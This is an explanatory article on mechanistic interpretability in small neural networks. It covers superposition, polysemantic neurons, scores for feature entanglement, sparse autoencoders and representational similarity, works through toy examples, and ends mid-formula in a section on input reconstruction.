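# How target function complexity affects the interpretability of features in small neural networks

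## Target functions, features and superposition

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to those of some input-output rule, called the target function. For most practical networks, nobody can write down the target function, such as the rule for whether a photograph shows a dog. Researchers who study the inside of networks therefore often train small ones on targets they choose, such as copying the input or computing the logical AND of two bits. Because they know in advance what the network has to compute, they can check whether its internal parts match.

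This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to break networks into parts a person can understand one at a time. This is harder when a single unit responds to several things at once, which may happen sometimes because the target depends on those things jointly and sometimes for reasons unrelated to the target.

### Neurons, weights and features

The simplest network with anything to interpret has one hidden layer between input and output. Each neuron in that layer multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the input (1, 0) gives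 a total of 1.5, so its activation is 1.5. The input (0, 1) gives a total of −1.5, so its activation is zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Without the nonlinear function, the two rounds of summing would reduce to one, and the network could compute only a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "bit 3 is on" or "there is a curve here", but the word has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, considers three working definitions and treats even its preferred one as tentative. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter specifies the features before training.

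Elhage and colleagues treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. For example, in a layer with two units and no ReLU, one feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the value 3, so it contributes (1.8, 2.4). Another has the direction (−0.8, 0.6) and the value 1. The activations are the sum of the two contributions, (1, 3). A linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the activations, recovers the first feature's value: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. The readout is exact here because the two directions are perpendicular. The activations are linear in the feature values, although the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input.

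### More features than dimensions

A plane can contain at most two directions at right angles to each other. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third lies along (0.6, 0.8). When only the third is active, with value 1, the readouts for the other two are 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0, an error called interference.

A network can tolerate interference if its features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two on/off features are stored in a single number h, equal to the first feature minus the second. One readout is ReLU(h) and the other is ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is on, h is 1 and the readouts are 1 and 0. If only the second is on, h is −1 and they are 0 and 1. The scheme fails when both are on, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither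 is on. If the features are independent and each occurs on 5% of inputs, this error occurs on one input in 400, whereas storing only one feature would produce an error on one input in 20. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout of h leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

This is a case of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements when the features are sparse enough. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions: every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. The recovery condition matters because features can overlap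 without being recoverable; for example, a layer could map a thousand features into a plane and lose nearly all of them.

Prieto and colleagues also found that interference can help a network reconstruct its input. They trained a network to compress records of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, and because the two words tend to occur together, activity from one improved the reconstruction of the other. Describing interference as noise is therefore most accurate for sparse features with little correlation between them, which is the usual setting in toy models.

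### Functions that force inputs together

Whether a target function itself requires a network to combine its inputs is a question that a little algebra can settle. Let f(a, b) be a function of two bits, and suppose it is a sum of separate responses, g(a) + h(b), where g and h can be anything at all. Then

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = g(0) + h(0) + g(1) + h(1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0).

AND, which is 1 only when both bits are on, breaks this rule because the left side is 0 + 1 and the right side is 0 + 0. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one bit is on, also breaks it, with 0 + 0 on the left and 1 + 1 on the right. No choice of g and h can reproduce either function.

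This kind of joint dependence is called an interaction. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (2020) defines two inputs as not interacting if the function is the sum of one part that ignores the first input and another that ignores the second. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) defines interactions for larger groups. The inputs in a group interact if the function is not a sum of parts that each leave out at least one of them. For example, x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) has a two-way interaction between x₁ and x₂ and a three-way interaction among x₂, x₃ and x₄. A three-way interaction can exist only if every pair within it also interacts.

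If every hidden neuron in a one-hidden-layer network had a nonzero weight on only one of the inputs a and b, the output would have the form g(a) + h(b) and would obey the rule above. A network of this kind that computes AND or XOR therefore needs at least one neuron with nonzero weights on both inputs. Tsang and colleagues prove that in deeper networks, interacting inputs must also meet at a common hidden unit in some layer. Sharing a hidden unit is much weaker evidence that inputs interact, because trained networks have nonzero weights almost everywhere, so on this criterion alone every input would appear to interact with every other.

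XOR needs very little machinery. The formula is a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1):

| a | b | a + b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth column is AND. The network counts how many bits are on and subtracts 2 if both are. Two neurons are enough, because a + b is never negative for bits, so one neuron can supply the count by computing ReLU(a + b) while the other computes AND. The interaction between the inputs comes entirely from the AND neuron. The counting neuron has weights on both inputs, but its ReLU never changes the sum, so it could be replaced by two separate neurons, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b).

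Copying a list of inputs and elementwise ReLU, the task of outputting ReLU(x) for each input x separately, are both tasks in which each output depends on exactly one input. A network with one neuron per output could compute elementwise ReLU without any neuron combining two inputs. If a trained network mixes inputs anyway, the target function isn't the cause. The network may have fewer neurons than functions to compute, or training may have left features on the same neuron although others were free. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) relies on the same reasoning when it treats a neuron that combines independent, non-interacting features as a clear case of mixing. It would be a mistake to judge a neuron that depends jointly on a and b the same way when the target is XOR, since the function may require such a neuron.

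How to interpret a neuron that combines several features depends on why it combines them. If the target function requires the combination, it will remain in a network of any width, and the neuron may have a clear meaning of its own, as the AND neuron does. If features share a neuron because there are too few neurons, the sharing may disappear in a wider network, and there is no reason to expect the particular mixture to mean anything. Sharing that results from training can persist even when the network has more than enough neurons.

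### Four meanings of "complexity"

In this research, "complexity" has at least four meanings, and a target function can be complex in one sense and simple in the others.

One meaning of target function complexity is the number of functions to compute relative to the number of neurons. Computing ReLU(x) for a single input is trivial, but computing it for each of 100 inputs with 50 neurons is hard because there are fewer neurons than functions. Complexity in this sense depends on both the target and the network, and a wide enough layer removes it.

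A target function's complexity also depends on how many of its inputs interact. Two inputs interact in AND and XOR, and three interact in the parity of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are on.

People also call a target complex when a linear readout of the inputs does not suffice. "Suffice" may mean matching the output exactly or only giving the correct yes/no answer after a cutoff. No weighted sum of a and b equals AND, but the rule "a + b is greater than 1.5" gives the right answer every time. XOR has no such rule. Suppose ua + vb + c were positive exactly when XOR is 1. Then u + c and v + c would both be positive, so their sum, u + v + 2c, would be positive. But c and u + v + c would both have to be zero or less, so their sum, which is also u + v + 2c, could not be positive.

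| Target | Inputs that interact | Equals a weighted sum plus a constant? | Correct after a cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one bit | none | yes | yes |
| ReLU of one signed number | none | no | output is not yes/no |
| AND of two bits | 2 | no | yes |
| XOR of two bits | 2 | no | no |
| Parity of three bits | 3 | no | no |

The last meaning of complexity is how long training takes. Simpler features tend to be learned first, and *Representation biases* (2025) reports that features learned earlier take up more of a network's internal activity. The function alone does not determine the order, since making a feature more common in the training data can change it. Pretraining a network on the hard feature also narrows the gap in activity between hard and easy features. Learning order does not seem to explain the whole gap, and neither does the fact that harder features have more possible representations.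 One analysis in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) counted all activity that depended only on the hard feature's inputs as representing that feature, whatever the pattern, and the gap was still large for features trained simultaneously. The paper proposes that both factors contribute, since networks learn hard features later and have more ways to represent them.

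XOR, for example, has at least two two-neuron representations. One is the counting network above, and another is ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which has one neuron for "a without b" and one for "b without a". The counting network produces identical activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the alternative does so for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each network distinguishes the two inputs that the other treats as identical, so no linear map turns either set of activations into the other. Two training runs on the same target could therefore end with different neurons, all of them easy to describe.

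No study seems to have varied a target along one of these scales and measured interpretability at every step. The evidence comes from separate experiments, most of which change more than one kind of complexity at once.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. People often use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably, but either can occur without the other.

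In the two-unit layer with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), both units respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so a linear readout recovers each feature perfectly. Shi and colleagues use a 45° turn to show that rotating a set of directions changes what each unit responds to but not the overlaps between directions. To interpret the two-unit layer, one only has to find the rotation that gives each unit a single feature. No such rotation exists for three features in a plane, so researchers who suspect superposition use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which look for more directions than the layer has units.

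ReLU acts on each unit separately, which breaks rotational symmetry and makes the units' own axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and typically reserve the word "neuron" for layers that have one. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. Superposition can also occur in layers without a privileged basis, such as the word embeddings of a language model (the lists of numbers that stand for words), where it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron is polysemantic.

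Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance, even when there are plenty of neurons for every feature, as Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). Before training, the weights are random, so two features may happen to match the same neuron best. With 1,000 neurons, any given pair of features has a one-in-a-thousand chance of this. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs, so we would expect about five such collisions. Training can then strengthen the overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, adds that noise during training, such as randomly switching neurons off, can also encourage mixing by spreading a single feature over several neurons.

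A list of polysemantic neurons therefore does not establish why they are polysemantic. Showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions requires counting the features that a decoder can recover.

### When a feature counts as understood

Labeling a neuron is easier than showing that the label is right. An interpretable abstraction is an internal unit or direction whose meaning has a short description that holds on new combinations of inputs and predicts what happens when someone alters the unit or direction.

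The AND neuron in the XOR network is interpretable. "Both bits are on" describes it completely and is correct for all four inputs. The description also correctly predicts that forcing the neuron to zero will change the output only when both bits are on. The output for (1, 1) rises from 0 to 2, and the other three outputs do not change. The neuron is as easy to understand as any other part of the network even though it combines two inputs, so the number of inputs a unit depends on is a poor guide to whether people can understand it.

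A neuron that is active on inputs 3, 17, 40 and 212, which have nothing in common, has no description shorter than that list. The single number h that stored two features has a short description: positive means the first feature, negative means the second, and zero means neither. This description is correct when at most one feature is active and wrong when both are, so an experimenter who switched features on one at a time would never notice the problem. A neuron that computes AND perfectly but has an outgoing weight of zero would pass the tests of description and new combinations, but altering it would not change the output.

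Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels. The weakest claim is that the activations carry some information about a feature. The strongest is that an account built from features predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. A successful linear readout falls near the bottom because it shows that the information is present but not whether the network uses it.

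## How superposition and feature entanglement are measured

Comparing superposition in two layers requires measuring how much each contains, as well as detecting whether it is present. Researchers have proposed several scores for this. Most require the network's weights and a complete list of its features, which limits them to toy models. The exception is a count based on activations, which uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find candidate features.

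To see how the scores differ, suppose a layer with two units stores five equally common features as arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each arrow is 72° from its two neighbors (cosine 0.31) and 144° from the other two arrows (cosine −0.81). Because the arrows have length 1, these cosines equal the dot products (multiply matching coordinates and add), so they are also the interference. When one feature is active with value 1, the linear readouts of the other four are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81.

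### Scores computed from the weights

Let Wᵢ be the arrow that stores feature i, and let Ŵᵢ be the same arrow rescaled to length 1. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i, meaning the fraction of a dimension that it occupies, as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum covers every feature, including i. In the pentagon it is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = 0.4. The five values add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Dimensionality is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others and 0 for one the layer does not represent. The 0 is a convention, since the formula would give 0/0.

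*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* calls the same quantity capacity and writes it as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

This is Dᵢ with the numerator and denominator multiplied by |Wᵢ|². The paper also shows that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature's value and its linear readout along its own arrow. In the pentagon, 40% of the variance in each readout comes from the feature itself, about 4% from each of the two neighboring features, and about 26% from each of the two on the far side.

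The paper proves that the capacities in a layer with N dimensions add up to at most N. The dot products Wᵢ · Wⱼ form a square matrix G, whose columns lie in a space of at most N dimensions. If P is the projection onto that space, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Gᵢᵢ² is at most Pᵢᵢ times the sum of the squares in column i, so the capacity Cᵢ is at most Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, so the capacities add up to at most N.

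The total capacity can be less than N. The previous section placed three features in a plane along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their capacities are 0.74, 0.61 and 0.50, for a total of 1.85 out of 2. The total is 0.15 short because each feature is read along its own arrow, which is not the best linear readout. The paper gives an alternative definition of capacity, equal to Pᵢᵢ, and suggests without checking that it corresponds to the best linear readout. The standard formula for linear regression confirms this for uncorrelated features of equal variance. Under this definition, the three capacities are 0.82, 0.68 and 0.50, which add up to exactly 2. The two definitions agree for the pentagon.

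A cruder score adds up the squares of all the weights, a total known as the squared Frobenius norm, and divides by the number of units:

‖W‖² / N

Elhage and colleagues use the sum as a rough count of learned features, because |Wᵢ|² is usually close to 1 for a feature the network represents and close to 0 for one it does not. The pentagon has 5/2 = 2.5 features per unit, or 0.4 dimensions per feature. However, the score depends on the lengths of the arrows as well as how many there are, so doubling every weight quadruples it even though the angles stay the same. They found that the arrows in trained pentagons are not exactly of unit length, because the network learns a small negative bias to cut off weak interference and rescales its weights to compensate. If that raised each squared length to 1.1, the score would rise from 2.5 to 2.75, even though the layer would still hold five features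 at the same angles.

Dimensionality avoids this problem but has the opposite one. A feature stored perpendicular to all the others scores 1 even if its arrow is only 0.001 long and any noise would drown it out. Dimensionality also doesn't show whether individual neurons are polysemantic. For example, both features in the previous section's tilted two-unit layer score 1.

A more serious weakness is that squaring the dot products removes their signs. If a single unit stores two features with weights 1 and −1, like the number h in the previous section, a decoder can recover either feature when it is active alone. If both weights are 1, a positive activation means that at least one feature is active, but no decoder can determine which. Yet both layers have dimensionalities of 0.5 and a squared norm of 2 per unit.

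Elhage and colleagues found that when two features tend to occur together and the layer has room for only one, the network stores their common component and discards the difference. Each feature in such a collapsed pair has a dimensionality of 0.5, the same as in a pair that the network can tell apart.

When features are correlated, capacity also may not equal the squared correlation between a feature and its readout. If two features always have the same value and share an arrow, the readout tracks each perfectly, so the squared correlation is 1, but the capacity formula still gives 0.5. The interference is helpful in this case, as it was for "December" and "Christmas" in the Wikipedia data of Prieto and colleagues.

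### The entanglement of a single feature

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a feature by its worst overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = the largest value of |Ŵᵢ · Ŵⱼ| over all j other than i

Every feature in the pentagon has an entanglement of 0.81, the absolute cosine between its arrow and each of the two on the far side. The cosine between neighbors is only 0.31, so it doesn't affect the score. Li and colleagues use the absolute value deliberately because they are concerned with editing. Pushing a network's activations along one arrow also changes the readout of every feature whose arrow isn't perpendicular to it, and lowering a readout is as much a side effect as raising it. For reading features out, the absolute value is too harsh, since a ReLU can remove negative interference. Two features with opposite arrows score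 1, the worst possible result, even though a network can tell them apart whenever only one is active.

Because the entanglement score depends on a single neighbor, it can rank features differently than dimensionality does by how well separated they are. A feature with one neighbor at a cosine of 0.5 has an entanglement of 0.5 and a dimensionality of 0.8. A feature with 100 neighbors, each at a cosine of 0.2, has an entanglement of only 0.2, but its dimensionality is also 0.2 because the small overlaps add up. The first feature is harder to edit without disturbing another feature, while the second has a much noisier linear readout if its neighbors are often active.

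The Welch bound limits how low entanglement can go. With M features in N dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((M − N) / ((M − 1)N)). This minimum can't always be reached. For the pentagon it is 0.61, but no arrangement of five arrows in a plane has a largest overlap that low. When signs don't matter, each arrow is equivalent to a line through the center, and the closest two of five lines in a plane can be at most 36° apart, which happens when the lines are evenly spaced. The cosine of 36° is 0.81, so the pentagon has the lowest overlap possible for five features in a plane.

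Li and colleagues used the measure to test whether a feature overlaps less with the others when the training data contain more of it. Their data came from three cyclic Markov chains, processes that step through a set of states in a repeating order. All three chains used the same four symbols but had different rules for moving between them. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, and the researchers counted each of the 12 sequences as a feature. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, with four layers and only four dimensions to carry information between layers. One chain contributed less data than the other two. The researchers varied how much less and trained ten networks on each mixture.

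The researchers estimated the feature directions by training probes, which are linear classifiers that take a network's activations as input, and using the probes' weights as the directions. They did this because they could not read the directions from the network's weights, as in the toy models above. The features of the rare chain started out more entangled than the other features. As the chain's share of the data grew, their entanglement fell toward the others' average of about 0.8.

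That average is high for 12 features in four dimensions, where the Welch bound is 0.43 and a largest overlap of 0.5 is achievable. One arrangement that achieves 0.5 consists of one vector from each opposite pair among the 24 vectors that have two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the other two equal to 0. The features in the trained networks were far from evenly spread. Some of the excess overlap may come from the probes, whose weights only estimate the directions that the network uses.

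The same paper extends the idea to Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The researchers trained versions of it on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum with a large share of toxic posts. Probes for toxicity were more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% forum text than in the one trained with none. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model's representation of toxicity was less entangled. The inference is plausible, but probe accuracy measures entanglement only indirectly, because a probe can also improve when the network represents a feature more strongly, with no change in the angles between features. Nobody has the list of the model's other features that would be needed to measure those angles.

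### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidate features

When the features are unknown, researchers estimate them from activations. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, so it cannot return more directions than the layer has units. For the pentagon, it would return two. A sparse autoencoder can return more because its directions need not be perpendicular and it is trained to use only a few of them for each input.

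Researchers first run the network on many inputs and record the activations of one layer. The network itself then stays fixed. For each recorded activation vector x, the autoencoder computes a longer list of numbers, the code z, and uses it to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(Ux + b)

x′ = Vz

The columns of V are the dictionary, a set of candidate feature directions that usually outnumber the units. Each number in the code gives the amount of one dictionary entry in the reconstruction. Training adjusts U, V and b to minimize

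|x − x′|² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the code, and λ sets its strength.

The penalty makes the code sparse. Suppose the dictionary contains the five pentagon arrows and x is (1, 0), which is the first arrow. The autoencoder could rebuild x from the first entry alone, with a total code size of 1. It could also combine the two neighboring entries in equal amounts, but each would need a coefficient of 1.62, for a total of 3.24. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first has a lower penalty and uses only one entry.

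The encoder also has to suppress interference. If the rows of U are the same five arrows, the products for x are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the two negative products to zero, and a bias of −0.31 brings the two small positive ones to zero. This leaves only the first entry, at 0.69, and slightly larger weights can restore its original size.

Without a further constraint, training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by doubling the length of the dictionary entries and halving the numbers in the code. To prevent this, researchers either hold the dictionary entries at length 1 or require the encoder and the dictionary to share weights. Some designs replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero.

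### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the codes into a measure of superposition. They add up how strongly each dictionary entry is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. The result, pᵢ, is the share of activity that belongs to entry i. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

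F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The superposition score is F divided by the number of units, N. A score above 1 indicates superposition. If an autoencoder recovers the pentagon perfectly, each of the five entries has a share of 0.2, so F = 5 and, with N = 2, the score is 2.5. Rare and weak entries add little to F, so F can be much smaller than the number of active entries. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 dictionary entries were active, but F was 5,600.

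Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference, citing a theorem by Claude Shannon about data compression. This holds when all features are equally active, but not in general. Suppose the five features of the pentagon have shares of 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%. F drops to 3.4, but a layer still needs five neurons to store five independent features without interference. If the shares are 96% and four times 1%, F is 1.25 and F/N is 0.63, which would mean there is no superposition even though the five features still share a plane.

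The score can also be too high. Suppose a layer has two units and each stores one feature that can be positive or negative. The features' directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. But the autoencoder's code can't contain negative numbers, so it needs one entry for the positive side of each feature and another for the negative side. This makes F 4 and F/N 2. The activations of a single signed feature can be identical to those of two features stored in opposite directions, so no method that receives only the activations can tell these cases apart.

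On the other hand, the activation-based score does separate the two arrangements that the weight-based scores confuse. An ideal autoencoder needs two dictionary entries for a pair of features in opposite directions and one for a pair that share a direction:

| Score | Requires | Pentagon | Two features, opposite directions, one unit | Two features, same direction, one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
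| Dimensionality or capacity | weights and feature list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared norm per unit | weights and feature list | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Entanglement | feature directions | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| F/N | activations and a trained autoencoder | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |

Because real autoencoders are imperfect, Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models. Each compressed 20 features into five neurons, and the features ranged from almost always active to almost never active. The researchers first computed reference values directly from the toy models' weights. They then trained autoencoders with 40 dictionary entries on 10,000 activation vectors from each model and computed F/N from the codes. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94. The squared norm failed the same test, ranging from 0.1 to 0.7 when computed from the autoencoders' weights, although the researchers expected values from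 1 to 4.

The reference values that Bereska and colleagues call ground truth are scores derived from the weights, not an independent count of recoverable features. The high correlation shows that using an autoencoder in place of the known weights mostly preserves the ranking. It doesn't show that the absolute values are right, because doubling every score would not change the correlation. The features in the toy models were also independent, which is the easiest case for a sparse autoencoder.

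The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. A large dictionary can split one feature into several entries that each respond to part of its range. If every feature of the pentagon split into two equally active entries, F would double to 10 with no change in the network. To test how much this matters, Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks of four bits each, then varied the dictionary size from 0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons.

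F leveled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty strength λ was 0.1 or 1. At λ = 0.01 it kept rising, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting, and at λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. A plateau suggests that the count reflects the network more than the dictionary. Its height still varies with the settings, so they recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. They apply the measure this way to networks that learn modular addition or classify images.

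Compiled programs provide another check. Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that translates short programs into transformer weights, to build networks that reverse or sort a sequence, and compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. F settled at about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. Once the number of dimensions fell below that, F fell with it and the networks began to fail, so F/N never rose meaningfully above 1. This is consistent with superposition requiring sparse features, because these programs use most of their features on every input. The evidence is indirect, since nobody counted the features independently here either.

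The measure also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Dropout, the random switching-off of neurons during training, encourages polysemantic neurons, but it reduced the superposition score F by up to half in networks trained on the parity tasks. The reduction was largest in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that spreading each feature over several neurons leaves less room for other features.

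All these results assume that each dictionary entry corresponds to one feature of the network. Besides splitting features, autoencoders can merge several into one entry, miss some, or learn entries that play no part in the network's computation. The formula also treats entries as independent, so it counts two entries that are always active together as two, although they may be parts of the same feature.

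### Dictionaries that learn pairs

Merging is easiest to study in a toy model small enough that every direction can be drawn. One such model has four features in two groups, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other. Every input has exactly one feature from each group, just as an object might have one of two colors and one of two shapes. A network that compresses these four features into two units tends to store x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions, because they never occur together, and to do the same with y₁ and y₂. With a suitable rotation, the x features lie along the horizontal axis and the y features along the vertical axis.

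If the two active features always have the same strength A, the activations are (A, A), (A, −A), (−A, A) or (−A, −A), which all lie on the diagonals. A dictionary of the four original directions needs two active entries for each input, whose sizes add up to 2A. A dictionary of the four diagonals, each of which represents a pair such as "x₁ with y₁", needs one active entry of size 1.41A. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty is lower for the diagonals. Sparse autoencoders trained on these activations mostly learn directions close to the diagonals, whatever the learning rate and penalty strength.

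It is debatable whether this is an error. The autoencoder receives only the activations, and these four sets of activations would be the same if the experimenter had defined the pairs as the features and switched them on one at a time. Nothing in the data favors the original list of features. One could therefore argue that the autoencoder found a good description of the data and that the experimenter's list was arbitrary.

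The objection is weaker if the two strengths vary independently. If each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the activations fill a square, and most inputs are no longer a multiple of a fixed pair. Autoencoders trained on this data learn the diagonals even more consistently, because the diagonals need a smaller total code size on average. If the strengths are a and b, the original directions need a total code size of a + b, which averages 1. The diagonals need 1.41 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94, only about 6% less.

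Here the data do give a reason to prefer the original directions, because the horizontal and vertical coordinates are statistically independent and the coordinates along the diagonals are not. Near a corner of the square, a large value on one diagonal forces a small value on the other. A method that looked for independent coordinates could use this difference, but the autoencoder's training objective includes only reconstruction error and code size.

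Showing the autoencoder some inputs with a single active feature should help, because the diagonals incur a larger penalty on those inputs. Rebuilding (a, 0) takes a code of size a with the original directions and 1.41a with the diagonals. If the strengths are independent, the original directions have the lower average penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. Autoencoders recover the original features more often when 75% of inputs contain a single feature, but still not reliably. The lower penalty for representing pairs of features together can't explain those failures, so the training process itself must sometimes settle on a poor solution.

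Adding a penalty on the cosines between dictionary entries, meant to push merged entries apart, doesn't help in this model. The four diagonals are at exactly the same angles to each other as the four original directions, so the penalty is the same for both dictionaries. Two dimensions are an extreme case, and autoencoders may avoid these poor solutions more easily in larger layers, but the incentive to merge features that usually occur together does not depend on the number of dimensions.

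### Comparing the representations of two networks

To test whether two networks have learned the same features, researchers usually give both the same inputs and compare their activations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) builds a table for each network of how similar its activations are for each pair of inputs, then checks whether pairs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the same kind of table with a different formula. Linear regression measures how well one network's activations predict the other's.

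Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that all three scores can mislead when the networks are in superposition. They assume that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With many inputs, RSA and linear CKA then depend only on each network's table of dot products between feature arrows, the G of the capacity proof. Both scores approach the cosine between the two networks' tables, treated as long lists of numbers, so they depend on how each network arranges its features as well as on which features it has.

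Two networks can store the same five features in a pentagon and still have a similarity of 0. If one network places the features around the pentagon in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another uses the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, features that are neighbors in one network are on far sides in the other. The networks have the same dimensionality, entanglement and F/N. But multiplying matching entries of their tables and adding the results gives exactly zero, so RSA and linear CKA both give a similarity of 0. Linear regression also explains none of the variance. A third network that stores only features 1 and 2, at right angles, has an RSA and CKA similarity of 0.4 to the first. It therefore scores as more similar to the first network than the second does, even though it shares only two of the five features.

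Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with random arrangements. Networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than more heavily compressed networks that shared all of them. For two networks that store the same features in unrelated random directions, the expected similarity is roughly the number of neurons divided by the number of features. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, that is about 0.1, even if each network retains enough information to recover every feature. Liu and colleagues don't consider the scores flawed, since they correctly measure how similar the activations are, but it is a mistake to treat a low score as evidence that the features differ.

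Liu and colleagues propose recovering the features first and comparing those. Recovery is possible in principle when few features are active at once. If k out of M features are active, recovery requires at least on the order of k ln(M/k) neurons, which is about 46 for 10 active features out of 1,000. In toy models above this threshold, they trained decoders with access to the true feature values, and the similarity scores based on the recovered features were close to 1.

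Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations alone scored much higher than the raw activations, and they approached but did not match the decoders with access to the true values. The remaining gap shows how much scores drop when a method has to discover the features without being told what they are. Below the threshold, all of the methods got worse. The tests used features that occur independently of each other. Liu and colleagues expect their qualitative conclusions to hold when features tend to occur together, but they leave the size of the effect to future work.

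## Reproducing the input through a narrow layer

Copying the input is one of the simplest target functions. It doesn't require a network to mix its inputs, so any mixing must come from the width of the layer, the data or the training.

Elhage and colleagues built their 2022 model around this task, and many later toy models are variations on it. It has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector x lists the values of n features, and the hidden layer h has m dimensions, fewer than n. Column i of W is the vector that represents feature i in h. The second step takes the dot product of h with each column, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU. Because the hidden layer has no ReLU, W affects the output only through the lengths of its columns and the angles between them, not through how they align with individual hidden units.

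Elhage and colleagues generated the data artificially. Each feature is zero with probability S, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

An error on a feature with importance 0.5 therefore adds half as much to the loss as the same error on a feature with importance 1. If the network doesn't store a feature, the bias can set the output to that feature's average value. For a stored feature, a negative bias removes weak interference.

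### What the network keeps

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. At 80% sparsity, with each feature active on a fifth of inputs, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger networks followed a similar pattern, and the less important features were the first to overlap. Without its final ReLU, the network stored only the most important features, one per dimension, at every level of sparsity.

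The formula for the error explains why the ReLU matters. Without it, and with uncorrelated features of equal variance and importance, the error is proportional to

Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

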